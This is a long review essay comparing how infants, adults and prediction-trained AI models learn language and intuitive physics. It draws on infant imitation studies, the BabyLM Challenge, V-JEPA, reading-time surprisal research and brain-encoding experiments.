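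By 14 months, infants can clearly learn by imitation. In a 1988 experiment, Meltzoff leaned forward and switched on a light box with his forehead. A week later, 8 of the 12 infants who had watched did the same, and none of the 24 who had not watched did. Infants would be unlikely to discover this by trial and error, since pressing the box with a hand is easier. They also copy selectively. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) found that 69 per cent used their head if the adult's hands had been free, but only 21 per cent did if the adult had been holding a blanket around herself. One interpretation is that infants copy the odd movement when the adult seems to have chosen it for a reason, though other researchers have proposed simpler explanations.

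Infants' own choices and expectations probably affect what they copy. *Curiosity‐based learning in infants* cites an experiment in which 16-month-olds imitated more actions on an object if they had chosen the object themselves. *Observational Learning and Generalization in Infant Grasps of Novel Tools* suggests that infants may watch an adult more closely when the adult holds a spoon by the wrong end, because this grip violates what they know about spoons.

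The evidence therefore supports Sutton's view of the first months, when infants learn to control their eyes, hands and voice mostly without examples to copy. He underrates imitation from about the first birthday onwards. But the infants who pressed the box with their forehead could already lean forward and aim, so they learned from the adult a new use for movements they had learned in other ways.

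### No separate training phase

Infants learn as they act, without the division between training and use that a language model has. In the predictive theories that Rabagliati and colleagues review, every sentence a child processes is an opportunity to learn. The infants in Goldstein and Schwade's experiment changed how they babbled while they were babbling. Infants also keep getting feedback on their actions, as when a dropped toy falls or a parent replies.

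Most of these experiments can't show whether the change was lasting or, like in-context learning, temporary. Saffran's infants heard their test words minutes after the stream, and Fazekas and colleagues ran all their phases within about 45 minutes. Reuter and colleagues say that they measured only short-term recall. The forehead experiment is more informative, because the infants remembered a single event for a week. A child's growing vocabulary shows that lasting changes happen, but not whether prediction errors cause them.

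Infants become less changeable with age. Under the error-based theory that Fazekas and colleagues tested, adults also learn from surprising sentences, but less than children do, because adults' knowledge of grammar rests on far more experience. This gradual decline is more like a falling learning rate than like developers freezing a model.

Sleep is the closest infants come to a separate learning phase. Gómez, Bootzin and Nadel (2006) played an artificial language to 15-month-olds and tested them four hours later. Infants who had napped recognised its abstract pattern in new sentences, while those who had stayed awake remembered only the particular sentences they had heard. So some learning continues after the input stops. But infants still take in input during sleep, since the newborns in Xiao and colleagues' experiment learned to expect a light while asleep.

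## How much of a child's learning can a prediction-trained model reproduce?

Researchers can train a model by prediction alone, which they can't do with a child. If a model trained this way on the kind of input children get learns something, such as which words are nouns, then prediction is in principle sufficient for learning it. Children may still learn it differently. Both PARSER, a model that stores chunks, and networks that predict the next letter can find words, so the success of either can't show which method infants use.

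A model's failure is also weak evidence, because a different network might succeed with the same input. A success is weak evidence about children if the model needed far more input than they get. This matters for an old dispute in linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that the speech children hear fits infinitely many grammars, so they must be born with knowledge that narrows the choice. *Predictive learning*, a textbook chapter on how brains might learn from prediction errors, argues that language models have settled the dispute against him because they master language without significant innate knowledge, but those models read more than anyone could hear in a lifetime.

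### Nouns and verbs from word order

The method goes back to the psychologist Jeffrey Elman, who in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990) trained small recurrent networks to predict the next item in a sequence. At each step, the network receives one item and a copy of its own internal activity from the previous step, which serves as a memory. Backpropagation then adjusts the network to reduce its prediction error.

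In one test, Elman ran 200 sentences together into a stream of 4,963 letters without spaces. After ten passes through the stream, the network's error was high at the start of each word and fell as the word went on. Its errors therefore roughly indicated where words began.

In another test, the network predicted whole words. A program wrote 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29. The network received each word as a string of 31 digits, all zeros except for a 1 in a position unique to that word, so the code didn't show whether the word was a noun or a verb. After six passes through the text, the network's outputs were close to the actual frequencies of each possible next word. Elman then froze the weights, ran the text through once more and averaged the network's internal activity for each word. The averages fell into two large groups, nouns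 and verbs. Verbs that need an object were separate from those that don't. Nouns divided into living and non-living things, then into smaller groups such as people, large animals and food.

The program had built its sentences from these same categories, so the pattern was certain to be in the data. Still, the network recovered it from word order alone, without built-in grammar or word labels. Real speech is much less regular, and a child has to cope with far more than 29 words.

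### A childhood's worth of text

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from a realistic amount of language. Entrants train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. At those rates, a child would take between about 17 months and five years to hear 10 million words, and at least 14 years to hear 100 million. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives a higher estimate of about 50 million words by the age of five, when children's grammar is close to an adult's. Commercial models train on trillions of words, and 100 million is only a ten-thousandth of one trillion.

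The models' training is less like a child's experience than the word counts suggest. Only 58 per cent of the organisers' standard collection is transcribed speech, and the rest includes children's stories and a simplified version of Wikipedia. Models may also go through the text up to ten times. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) concede in the rules for the latest round, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, that children don't hear everything repeatedly, although they may relearn from memory.

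The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "The cats on the mat sleep" and "The cats on the mat sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and individual people score about 90. The best BabyLM model in Bazin and colleagues' comparison, GPT-BERT, scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. However, GPT-BERT learns partly by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, which a listener can't do. The best model trained purely on next-word prediction, a version of GPT-2, scored 75 per cent after training on 100 million words.

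Models do worse on the rarer constructions that Chomsky's argument is about. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. A learner who moved the first one would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversations with children didn't learn the correct rule. In another study, GPT-2 models did barely better than chance at forming questions, and increasing their training text from 10 to 50 million words didn't help.

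Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models have neither refuted Chomsky nor proved him right. They also doubt that the models learn as children do, because the kind of training text seems to matter so little. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of child-directed conversation had the same BLiMP scores as models trained on an equal amount of Wikipedia text. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since BLiMP tests grammar that occurs in nearly any text. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) is more favourable to the models, finding that entries from the 2024 BabyLM round had learned a wide range of constructions, including some that look the same on the surface.

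The 2026 round added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) led that track when it was submitted, scoring 11 points above its baseline. Part of the gain came from training on text that a large language model had summarised and translated, so making the input less like a child's can raise scores.

### Does it help to correct what the model writes?

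In all the training described so far, the model learns from text it didn't write. Babies also hear how people respond to their own sounds, and prompt replies from their mothers improved their babbling. In 2025, the BabyLM organisers added an interaction track to test whether feedback on a model's own output helps it learn (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). A larger model acted as the teacher and could correct or score the student's text, but entrants couldn't give the student the teacher's weights or next-token distributions. The student could read at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and write at most another 100 million.

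The organisers' baseline was a small GPT-2 network. It was given the first half of a passage and wrote a continuation, which Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, revised for grammar, coherence and relevance. The GPT-2 network first trained on the revised passage with the ordinary next-token loss. A second step raised the probability of Llama's version relative to the network's own. The winning entry, BLM, used reward training instead. It continued a story, and a Llama model scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity.

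These are some of the results for the 100-million-word limit. The human-likeness score covers tests such as whether words that are improbable for the model also slow human readers down.

| Model | Feedback on its own output | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| GPT-BERT, trained mostly on hidden words | No | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| GPT-BERT, trained mostly on next words | No | 60.2 | 26.5 |
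| Interaction baseline | Yes | 54.1 | 20.4 |
| BLM | Yes | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The fairest comparison is between plain GPT-2 and the interaction baseline, because they use the same kind of network. The interaction baseline, which was trained with feedback, scored slightly lower on the language tasks and slightly higher for human-likeness. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that training through interaction is not yet as effective as training on existing text. For 2026, the organisers dropped the separate track because it had attracted few entries and none had beaten the best models trained without feedback. Entrants to the other tracks may now use a teacher.

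This is weak evidence that feedback doesn't matter to children. Only four teams entered, and the teacher was a language model that marked stories, which is very different from a mother who smiles and answers. Many of the tests also compare the probabilities a model gives to ready-made sentences, so they could miss an improvement in what it writes. Small models' writing has much room for improvement. In an example from *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025), a small model answered a question about what it liked to do in summer by repeating the question and remarking that the months are hotter and colder. Further training with a teacher model did make such models' replies more grammatical and coherent.

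### Words from one child's camera

Text alone can't teach a model what a ball looks like. Vong and colleagues trained a model on recordings from a camera that one child wore on the head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings included 61 hours of video, about 1 per cent of the child's waking life in that period, and 37,500 transcribed utterances. One network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more similar when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less similar when they didn't.

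The model is trained to match words with pictures rather than to predict the next word, so training it tests whether a child could learn words by association.

In the test, the model received a word and four frames from the child's recordings, and had to choose the frame that showed the object the word named. It was right 61.6 per cent of the time over 22 words, against 25 per cent for guessing. A version trained on randomly paired frames and utterances scored 26.7 per cent, so the model had learned from how the child's sights and sounds were paired. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored only about five points more than the child-trained model.

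The model did much worse on new pictures of single objects against a white background. It scored 34.7 per cent across 64 words, while CLIP got nearly all of them right. Some of its errors arose because it learned from a small sample of one child's life. For example, people mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so the model linked the word to sand.

The study shows that association is enough to begin learning the names of visible things. It used still frames, which give little information about verbs, and written transcripts, in which the speech was already divided into words. The model also trained on the same recordings many times.

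### A video model and impossible events

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) studied V-JEPA, a Meta model trained by prediction on video without any text. During training, the software hides large blocks of each clip. One network converts video into an abstract description, again a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the description of the hidden parts from the visible ones. Since V-JEPA doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable details.

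After training, the researchers froze the weights and showed the model the kind of impossible events that surprise infants, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. V-JEPA predicted the description of the next frames from the frames so far. "Surprise" was the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted numbers and the actual ones. For example, if the prediction were (0.2, 0.7) and the actual description (0.1, 0.9), the surprise would be 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The videos came in pairs, one possible and one impossible, and the model was right if its average surprise was higher for the impossible one.

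V-JEPA was right for 98 per cent of the pairs in a test set called IntPhys, 66 per cent in GRASP and 62 per cent in InfLevel, where guessing would give 50. Garrido and colleagues also tested a slightly smaller version, trained only on how-to videos, against networks with random weights. These are some of the results, as percentages of pairs judged correctly:

| Principle | Test set | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
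|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects continue to exist | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Objects don't jump from place to place | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Objects fall when nothing supports them | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Hidden objects continue to exist | InfLevel | 72.1 | 52.5 |

The model did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on solidity, the principle that objects can't pass through each other. Yet the 11-month-olds who saw a toy car apparently go through a wall learned more about the car afterwards. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos, which the model also sees only in clips of a few seconds.

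The comparison models show that prediction alone is not sufficient. VideoMAEv2 also learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, but it predicts pixels, and it scored only marginally above untrained networks. Its training videos differed from V-JEPA's too, so the choice of what to predict may not explain the whole gap between them. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two large models that learned mainly from text, also scored only marginally above untrained networks when asked to identify the impossible video. Their successors may do better.

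A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video still judged over 70 per cent of the IntPhys pairs correctly for every principle. A baby who is awake half of the time sees that much in 11 days. But every version was trained on the equivalent of 30 years of video, so this one went through the same 128 hours about 2,000 times.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner can acquire these principles without innate knowledge of objects. Their evidence supports this for the principles on which the model succeeded. They also found that both V-JEPA and adults did worse when the impossible event took place behind something. Shared errors are better evidence for a shared mechanism than shared successes, but these errors may only reflect the difficulty of the task, since hidden events are harder for anyone.

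In this test, V-JEPA predicts without generating anything. Each prediction starts from the real video, so the model's own errors never enter its input, and each can be checked against what the video shows a moment later. The same is true of a language model when it reads a prompt and the software calculates the loss. The results are therefore evidence about prediction in the full sense, but they don't show whether a model could use what it has learned to act. The surprise also has no lasting effect on V-JEPA, whereas infants went on to explore the object that had surprised them.

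### What children have that the models lack

The most obvious gap between children and models is in the amount of data they need. By the age of five, children have mastered grammar that the best next-word models still get wrong after several passes through twice as many words as a child has heard. Models trained on trillions of words become fluent, but their fluency doesn't show what a child could learn from far fewer words. The two models trained on video are closer to children in how much distinct material they need, though they also rely on repetition.

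Children also choose much of their input. Vong and colleagues' model was trained on footage from a camera on a child's head, so the child had selected what the footage showed, often while someone was talking about it. BabyLM entrants have tried ordering their models' training texts from simple to complex, without consistent benefit. Using the model's own errors to select its input has a stronger effect. For example, the 2025 winner on language tasks among models trained on 10 million words concentrated on the words the model predicted poorly. Infants seem to select their input differently, since they look longest at moderately surprising events.

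None of these models has a body. V-JEPA can predict what will happen to a cup, but it cannot take into account that someone is about to push it. Garrido and colleagues suggest that a learner may have to handle objects to understand how they interact, which might explain the poor results on collisions. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, raises a similar doubt in its title. Merely adding pictures has not helped in BabyLM, where no entry trained on text and images has beaten the organisers' baselines in the last two rounds. The image data the organisers supplied may be part of the reason.

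Goals are the hardest part of a child's learning to reproduce in a model. BLM's reward came from a teacher's marks for its stories, while a toddler who says "juice" usually wants some and finds out at once whether the word worked. Elman wrote in 1990 that listeners do predict, but that "prediction is not the major goal of the language learner". A child could still learn a great deal from prediction errors while trying to get something else, but we can't tell from models trained only to predict how much of that learning would come from the errors and how much from pursuing the goal.

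## Do adults predict what they hear, and do they speak by the same means?

A language model reads and writes with the same weights, which it acquired by predicting text. People might similarly learn language by predicting what others will say, and then use that learning when they speak. Adults are easier to test than infants because they can guess the next word of a sentence on request. Researchers can then compare those guesses with reading speed and brain activity.

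### Surprising words take longer to read

People read a word faster when the context makes it likely. In *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) analysed six datasets of people reading English texts, with over 2.2 million measurements in total. They took the probability of each word from several language models and asked whether reading time follows that probability or the word's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability.

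If readers save time by preparing for likely words, the time saved should be proportional to a word's probability. A fall in probability from 0.5 to 0.25 should slow a reader 25 times as much as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01. If reading time follows surprisal, both falls should have the same effect, because halving the probability always adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to surprisal. The data favoured surprisal. Reading times kept rising as probability fell below 0.02, where advance preparation could hardly have made a difference.

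There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose a reader gives a probability to every way a sentence might turn out. After "The cat sat on the", the versions that continue with "floor" have a total probability of 0.3. When "floor" appears, the probabilities of all other versions drop to zero, and the remaining ones are divided by 0.3 so that they add up to 1 again. The KL divergence between the new and old probabilities is the average logarithm of their ratio, which is ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.20, the same as the surprisal of "floor". Reading time would then measure how much a word changes the reader's interpretation.

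A word can change a reader's expectations only if the reader already has some, but these needn't include a guess at the next word. In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) point out that surprisal originally measured how hard it is to fit a word into the grammar of a sentence.

### The "a" and "an" experiment

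Brain recordings raise the same difficulty. About 400 milliseconds after a person reads or hears a word, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative voltage called the N400, which is smaller for words that people expect. Researchers usually measure expectation by cloze probability, the percentage of people who continue a sentence with a given word. *Strong Prediction* (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2024) found that surprisal computed by the language model GPT-3 also explains several known N400 effects. But the N400 comes after the word, so a small one could mean that the reader predicted the word or merely found it easy to fit into the sentence.

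In *Probabilistic word pre-activation during language comprehension inferred from electrical brain activity* (2005), DeLong, Urbach and Kutas tried to separate the two by looking at the word before the expected one. When people complete "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", 86 per cent continue with "a", and 89 per cent then add "kite". A reader who expects "kite" should be surprised by "an", although "a" and "an" mean the same. Hanna and Ameisen used the same feature of English to show that a language model represented "accountant" before it wrote "an".

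In the experiment, 32 people each read 80 sentences. The N400 was smaller for more expected nouns and for more expected articles. Many researchers took this as strong evidence that people predict particular words, down to their first sound. But the analysis reduced 2,560 measurements to ten averages, one for each tenth of the probability scale. The lowest tenth contained 37.5 per cent of the data and the highest only about 4 per cent. At one electrode, the correlation was 0.68, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.92.

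Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, repeated the experiment with 334 people in nine laboratories. They registered their analyses in advance, including one that used every single measurement instead of ten averages. It gave these differences in the N400 between a word that nobody expects and one that everybody expects:

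| | Difference (microvolts) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 2.22 | 1.76 to 2.69 |
| Articles | 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.67 |

The effect for nouns was significant in every laboratory. The effect for articles was not significant overall, and when Nieuwland and colleagues repeated the original analysis, no laboratory found it at the electrodes where DeLong and colleagues had. Even the 0.29 may be partly noise, because the same comparison gave 0.16 for a period just before the article appeared, when it couldn't yet have had any effect. The participants' brains responded to errors such as "an kite", so they did know the rule.

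This result fails to confirm one kind of prediction, and it can be reconciled with other results in several ways. "An" doesn't rule out the kite, since the sentence could continue with "an old kite". In large collections of English text, a noun directly follows "a" or "an" only a third of the time. Spanish articles are more informative, because "el" signals a masculine noun whatever words come before the noun. Some studies have found a brain response to an article of the wrong gender, though only when the noun was very predictable. Another group reanalysed the data from the nine laboratories using the logarithm of cloze probability, and found a small but significant effect for articles.

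Evidence that listeners predict sounds is also fragile. In *Can You Hear What's Coming?*, Poulton and Nieuwland (2022) failed to reproduce an earlier finding that they do, even with 48 people, more than twice as many as in previous studies. People may therefore expect a meaning, and perhaps a grammatical gender, without expecting an exact form. A language model has to predict the form too, because "a" and "an" are different tokens and it must give each a probability.

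### Looking for the word before it arrives

The most direct evidence that listeners predict words would be brain activity that represents a word before the speaker says it. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues looked for such activity in nine people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains and listened to a half-hour podcast (*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, 2022).

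They also asked 50 other people to guess each of the podcast's 5,113 words from the words before it. On average, 28 per cent of the guesses were right, compared with 6 per cent for always guessing "the". The share of people who guessed a word correctly correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave it. So people can predict words in a natural story, and they find roughly the same words predictable as a language model does. But these people were trying to guess, so their results don't show whether the nine patients, who were only listening, also predicted words.

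Goldstein and colleagues represented each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. For each electrode and each moment, they fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to the recorded brain activity, then tested the fit on words they had left out. A word's embedding predicted activity better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2 guessed the wrong word, activity before the word began reflected that guess, and activity afterwards reflected the word the patient heard. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was higher if the word was surprising.

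Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, tested whether listeners predict several words ahead. They used brain scans of 304 people listening to stories, and predicted the scans from GPT-2's internal activity at the current word. Adding information about upcoming words improved the fit by 23 per cent on average. The improvement was greatest when this information reached eight words ahead, about three seconds of speech. Areas at the front of the brain seemed to predict further ahead than areas nearer to those that process sound.

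Caucheteux and colleagues concluded that the brain predicts at several distances and levels of abstraction at once, whereas GPT-2 learned to predict only the next token. They then trained GPT-2 to also predict its own internal representation of the text eight words ahead, which improved its match with activity in frontal and parietal areas by a little over 2 per cent.

### Other reasons for a good match

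A language model can resemble the brain without the brain predicting anything. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) compared 97 representations of language, taken from models built for various purposes, with brain scans of five people listening to stories. Representations that were better for predicting the next word also matched the brain scans better (a correlation of 0.85). But how well a representation matched the scans also correlated with how useful it was for reconstructing the other representations (0.86) and with how well it could reconstruct the features of an English-to-German translation program (0.78).

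None of the five listeners spoke fluent German, so their brains presumably did not understand English by translating it into German. Antonello and Huth suggest that grammar, topic and meaning are useful for predicting words, translating and understanding, so a model trained on any of these tasks learns features that the brain also uses.

They also compared the layers of GPT-2. The last of its 12 layers is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth matched the brain better, and the last layer explained no brain activity beyond what the ninth explained. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, extended this comparison to six language models and three speech models. They measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways its activity varies. The layers with the highest intrinsic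 dimension, which contain the most abstract information about a text, tended to match the brain best. Once they accounted for intrinsic dimension, a layer's ability to predict the next word explained nothing more about its match with brain scans, and relatively little more about its match with electrode recordings.

Defenders of predictive theories can answer that the brain predicts ideas rather than words, as Caucheteux and colleagues propose, so the last layer of GPT-2 is the wrong layer to compare with the brain. Antonello and Huth find this plausible but too vague to test until someone specifies what it rules out. They regard their results as a reason not to count these matches as support for predictive theories, but not as evidence against those theories.

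Their objection does not explain the brain activity before a word, but Schönmann and colleagues offer an explanation. Neighbouring words are related, so a word contains information about the words before it. Someone who hears "Holmes" can guess that the previous word was "Sherlock". An embedding of "Holmes" may therefore predict the earlier brain activity only because the brain was responding to "Sherlock" at the time.

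Schönmann and colleagues tested this by replacing the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, which can't predict anything. A word's embedding could still be used to predict the sound before the word began, and this worked better for more predictable words. Both effects also appeared in the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used. Two methods meant to remove the influence of neighbouring words did not eliminate the effects. In a set of recordings with computer-generated speech, the advantage for predictable words was missing from both the sound and the brain activity.

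The same explanation could apply when GPT-2 predicted the wrong word. GPT-2 computed its prediction from the preceding words, so the prediction carries information about those words, which the patient's brain was still processing.

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*. They fitted a formula relating word embeddings to brain activity about 300 milliseconds after the start of a word, then applied it to earlier activity. If the brain had activated the word in advance, the formula should have worked there too, but it worked only in a short period just before the word. Adding information about earlier words improved the fit, but adding information about upcoming words improved it only once the person had heard them. The long-range forecasts that Caucheteux and colleagues reported may therefore be a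 product of slow scans, which blur several words together and track brain activity far less precisely in time than these recordings do.

The brain might also encode a predicted word differently from a word it has heard. The formula would then fail even if the brain did predict. Azizpour and colleagues' result is evidence against the brain activating words in their usual form ahead of time, but not against every kind of prediction.

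Schönmann and colleagues accept that people predict language but doubt that this method can show it. In a commentary on their study, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) asks for experiments that intervene in the process instead of correlating more recordings. The evidence from brain responses after a word has held up better. *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) reports that surprisal still predicts activity in the brain's language areas after the effect of speaking rate is removed.

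In *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability* (September 2026), Copeland and Payne reviewed how well the evidence on reading fits predictive coding, the theory that each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and receives only the errors in return. The theory fits the N400 and the faster reading of expected words. It is harder to reconcile with a separate brain response to plausible but unexpected words. They concluded that predictive coding is probably not the only basic mechanism of language.

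### Better predictors are not always more human

In Shain and colleagues' data, GPT-2 fitted human reading times better than GPT-3 did, although GPT-3 has over a thousand times as many weights and predicts text more accurately. If people were simply very good next-word predictors, the more accurate model should have fitted better. GPT-3 was trained on far more text than any person has read, so it may readily predict names and facts that slow a human reader.

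Post-training affects how well models match reading times differently from how well they match brain recordings. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin reported in 2024 that base models' probabilities often matched reading times better than those of models trained to follow instructions. This makes sense because post-training moves a model's probabilities away from how often people write each word. But in a 2023 study, Aw and colleagues found that instruction training generally improved the match between a model's internal activity and brain recordings, without a similar improvement for reading times. A model can therefore get worse at predicting text and still develop features more like the brain's, as one would expect from Antonello and Huth's explanation.

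### Predicting by preparing to speak

In 2013, the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that people predict what others will say partly with the system they use to speak.

Pickering and Garrod's theory starts from how the brain controls movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts what the movement will feel like and compares this prediction with what happens. Pickering and Garrod argue that speakers likewise predict the meaning, grammar and sound of their own words before they say them, and that they notice a slip of the tongue when the words they are producing don't match the prediction.

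On this theory, listeners silently imitate the speaker. They work out what they would be trying to say if they had spoken the words so far, adjust for differences between themselves and the speaker, and then predict the next words as they would predict their own. Pickering and Garrod also accept that listeners can predict more simply, from what they have heard follow similar words in the past. This simpler kind of prediction is closer to what pretraining rewards.

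The best-known developmental evidence comes from a 2012 experiment by Nivedita Mani and Falk Huettig, in which 2-year-olds looked at a cake after hearing "eats". Anticipation was related to how many words a child could say but not to how many the child understood. One would expect this if prediction uses the speech system, though it is only a correlation.

Nieuwland and colleagues regard their result for "a" and "an" as a serious challenge to the theory, or at least to its claim that listeners routinely prepare the first sound of the next word. The result would not rule out a weaker version, in which listeners prepare the word's meaning but not its sound.

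If Pickering and Garrod are right, speakers predict how an utterance will turn out and then get evidence of how it did, so producing language itself involves prediction errors. This would be an important difference from language models, because nothing checks a model's probabilities when it writes.

### How listening could train speaking

In *Becoming Syntactic* (2006), Franklin Chang, Gary Dell and Kathryn Bock described a network that learns to produce sentences from its errors in predicting the sentences it is given. Part of it is a recurrent network like Elman's, which learns by predicting the next word.

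The other part represents the message, or what the sentence is about. For "The boy gave the girl a book", the message specifies an act of giving and links "boy" to the giver, "girl" to the receiver and "book" to the thing given. During training, the network often has access to the message, as a child might work out from the situation what an adult is talking about. It can then learn the order in which English puts the giver, the receiver and the thing given. Because the network stores roles separately from the things that fill them, it can use a word in a role that the word never had in training.

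To speak, the network receives a message but no sentence. It computes which word should come first, produces it, takes that word as its next input and continues until the sentence is complete. It uses the weights it acquired by predicting other people's words, without separate training in speaking. This is the closest proposal in psychology to pretraining a language model and then using it to generate text.

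| | Base language model | Chang, Dell and Bock's network |
|---|---|---|
| Source of learning | Errors in predicting the next token of a text | Errors in predicting the next word of a sentence it hears |
| Starting point for new language | A prompt | A message |
| Next input while producing | The token just written | The word just spoken |
| Learning after the initial training | Normally none | Continues with each sentence it hears |

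Because the model kept learning, Chang, Dell and Bock could test it against human speech. People tend to reuse sentence forms they have just encountered, an effect called structural priming. After "The boy gave the girl a book", they are more likely to describe a different picture as "The man showed the woman a hat" than as "The man showed a hat to the woman". The network shows the same effect. When "girl" comes straight after "gave the" in its input, the prediction error strengthens the order with the receiver first, and the changed weights then affect how the network words its next message.

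Bock and Zenzi Griffin found in 2000 that priming in people could persist across ten unrelated sentences. The network reproduced this because its weights stay changed. A language model can also repeat a form with its weights frozen, because the earlier sentence is still in its context. People rarely remember ten sentences word for word, so a small lasting change is a more natural explanation for their priming.

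The theory also implies that unexpected forms should have a stronger effect, but Fazekas and colleagues found only modest support for this. The network learned a small artificial version of English, and its designers built in the division between roles and the things that fill them. It therefore shows that prediction errors made while listening could train speech in a system that already has that division, but not that people mainly learn to talk this way.

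### Speaking from a message or from the last word

In most theories of speech, a person first has something to communicate and then finds words for it. Someone who wants to tell a friend that the train leaves at nine knows the time before choosing a sentence. Speakers sometimes swap two words, as in "put the oven in the cake", which suggests the later word was already active when they said the earlier one.

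Language models can plan ahead as people do. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, represented "rabbit" before it wrote the line that ended with that word. The clearer difference is that a speaker has an intended message, which the words can fail to match. A person who says "turn left" but means "right" has made a mistake, however likely "left" was in that context, whereas a base model that samples "left" has no prior intention that would make the choice wrong.

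The psychologist Elan Barenholtz rejects this picture of human speech. In an exchange with readers of his newsletter, he argues that people also produce language one unit at a time, choosing each based on what came before. He describes human language as a kind of language model that exists alongside an "animal" intelligence that feels. He thinks people learn language by hearing words in sequence, naturally predicting the next one and finding out whether they were right.

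He mainly argues that language models show that language contains enough structure to generate itself. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence for next-token prediction to work so well if people produced language by some other means, such as rules of grammar or links to the world. He adds that people understand and produce sentences step by step, that less predictable words take more effort, and that people make more errors matching a verb to its subject when the two are farther apart. He answers the objection that speakers look ahead by saying that a next-token generator can also take the future into account, because it has learned where similar sentences lead.

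One reader with long experience of learning languages objected that learners try to work out what the other person means rather than guess the next word. The same reader asked whether a token, for a person, is a sound, a word or something else. Barenholtz answered that he didn't know, but that the exact unit may not matter much, since language models work with many ways of dividing text. Another reader asked how people could have invented complex numbers if they only continue familiar sequences.

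The coincidence is smaller than Barenholtz suggests. Even if people start from a message when they speak, their text would still contain regular patterns, and a model could learn those patterns without using the process that produced them. The success of language models shows that next-token generation is one way to produce fluent language, but it doesn't show that people produce it that way. Barenholtz also cites similarities between language models and brain scans, but Antonello and Huth's German example shows that such similarities reveal little about the task a brain performs. The effect of predictability on effort concerns listening and reading more than speech.

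Barenholtz's view also partly agrees with the usual one, because he accepts that perception and language pass messages to each other. If a feeling of thirst can prompt the language system to produce "Could I have some water?", then something outside language has already determined the purpose of the sentence. The views still differ on how the words follow. Chang, Dell and Bock's network combines both ideas: it produces each word using the message and the previous words. Barenholtz says he is still looking for "killer experiments" that could test his theory directly.

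## Does the gap between training and generation count against prediction as a basis of cognition?

A language model learns from prediction errors during training but receives none when it generates text. Its ability to hold a conversation without them might suggest that minds don't need prediction either. Whether this follows depends on what prediction is supposed to do for a mind, and theories of predictive processing differ on that.

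The most modest view, the learning claim, is that brains learn through prediction error. It is about where the brain's abilities come from, and it leaves open what the brain does when it uses them. The processing claim adds that the brain predicts its sensory input from moment to moment and perceives by correcting those predictions. The unifying claim is that everything the mind does, including moving the body, serves to reduce prediction error.

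Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard gave the processing claim its best-known form in 1999, with a computer model of the visual cortex based on predictive coding. After training on images of natural scenes, some units responded strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one, as some cells in the real visual cortex do. Long lines are common in such scenes, so the level above predicted them, leaving little error for these units to send.

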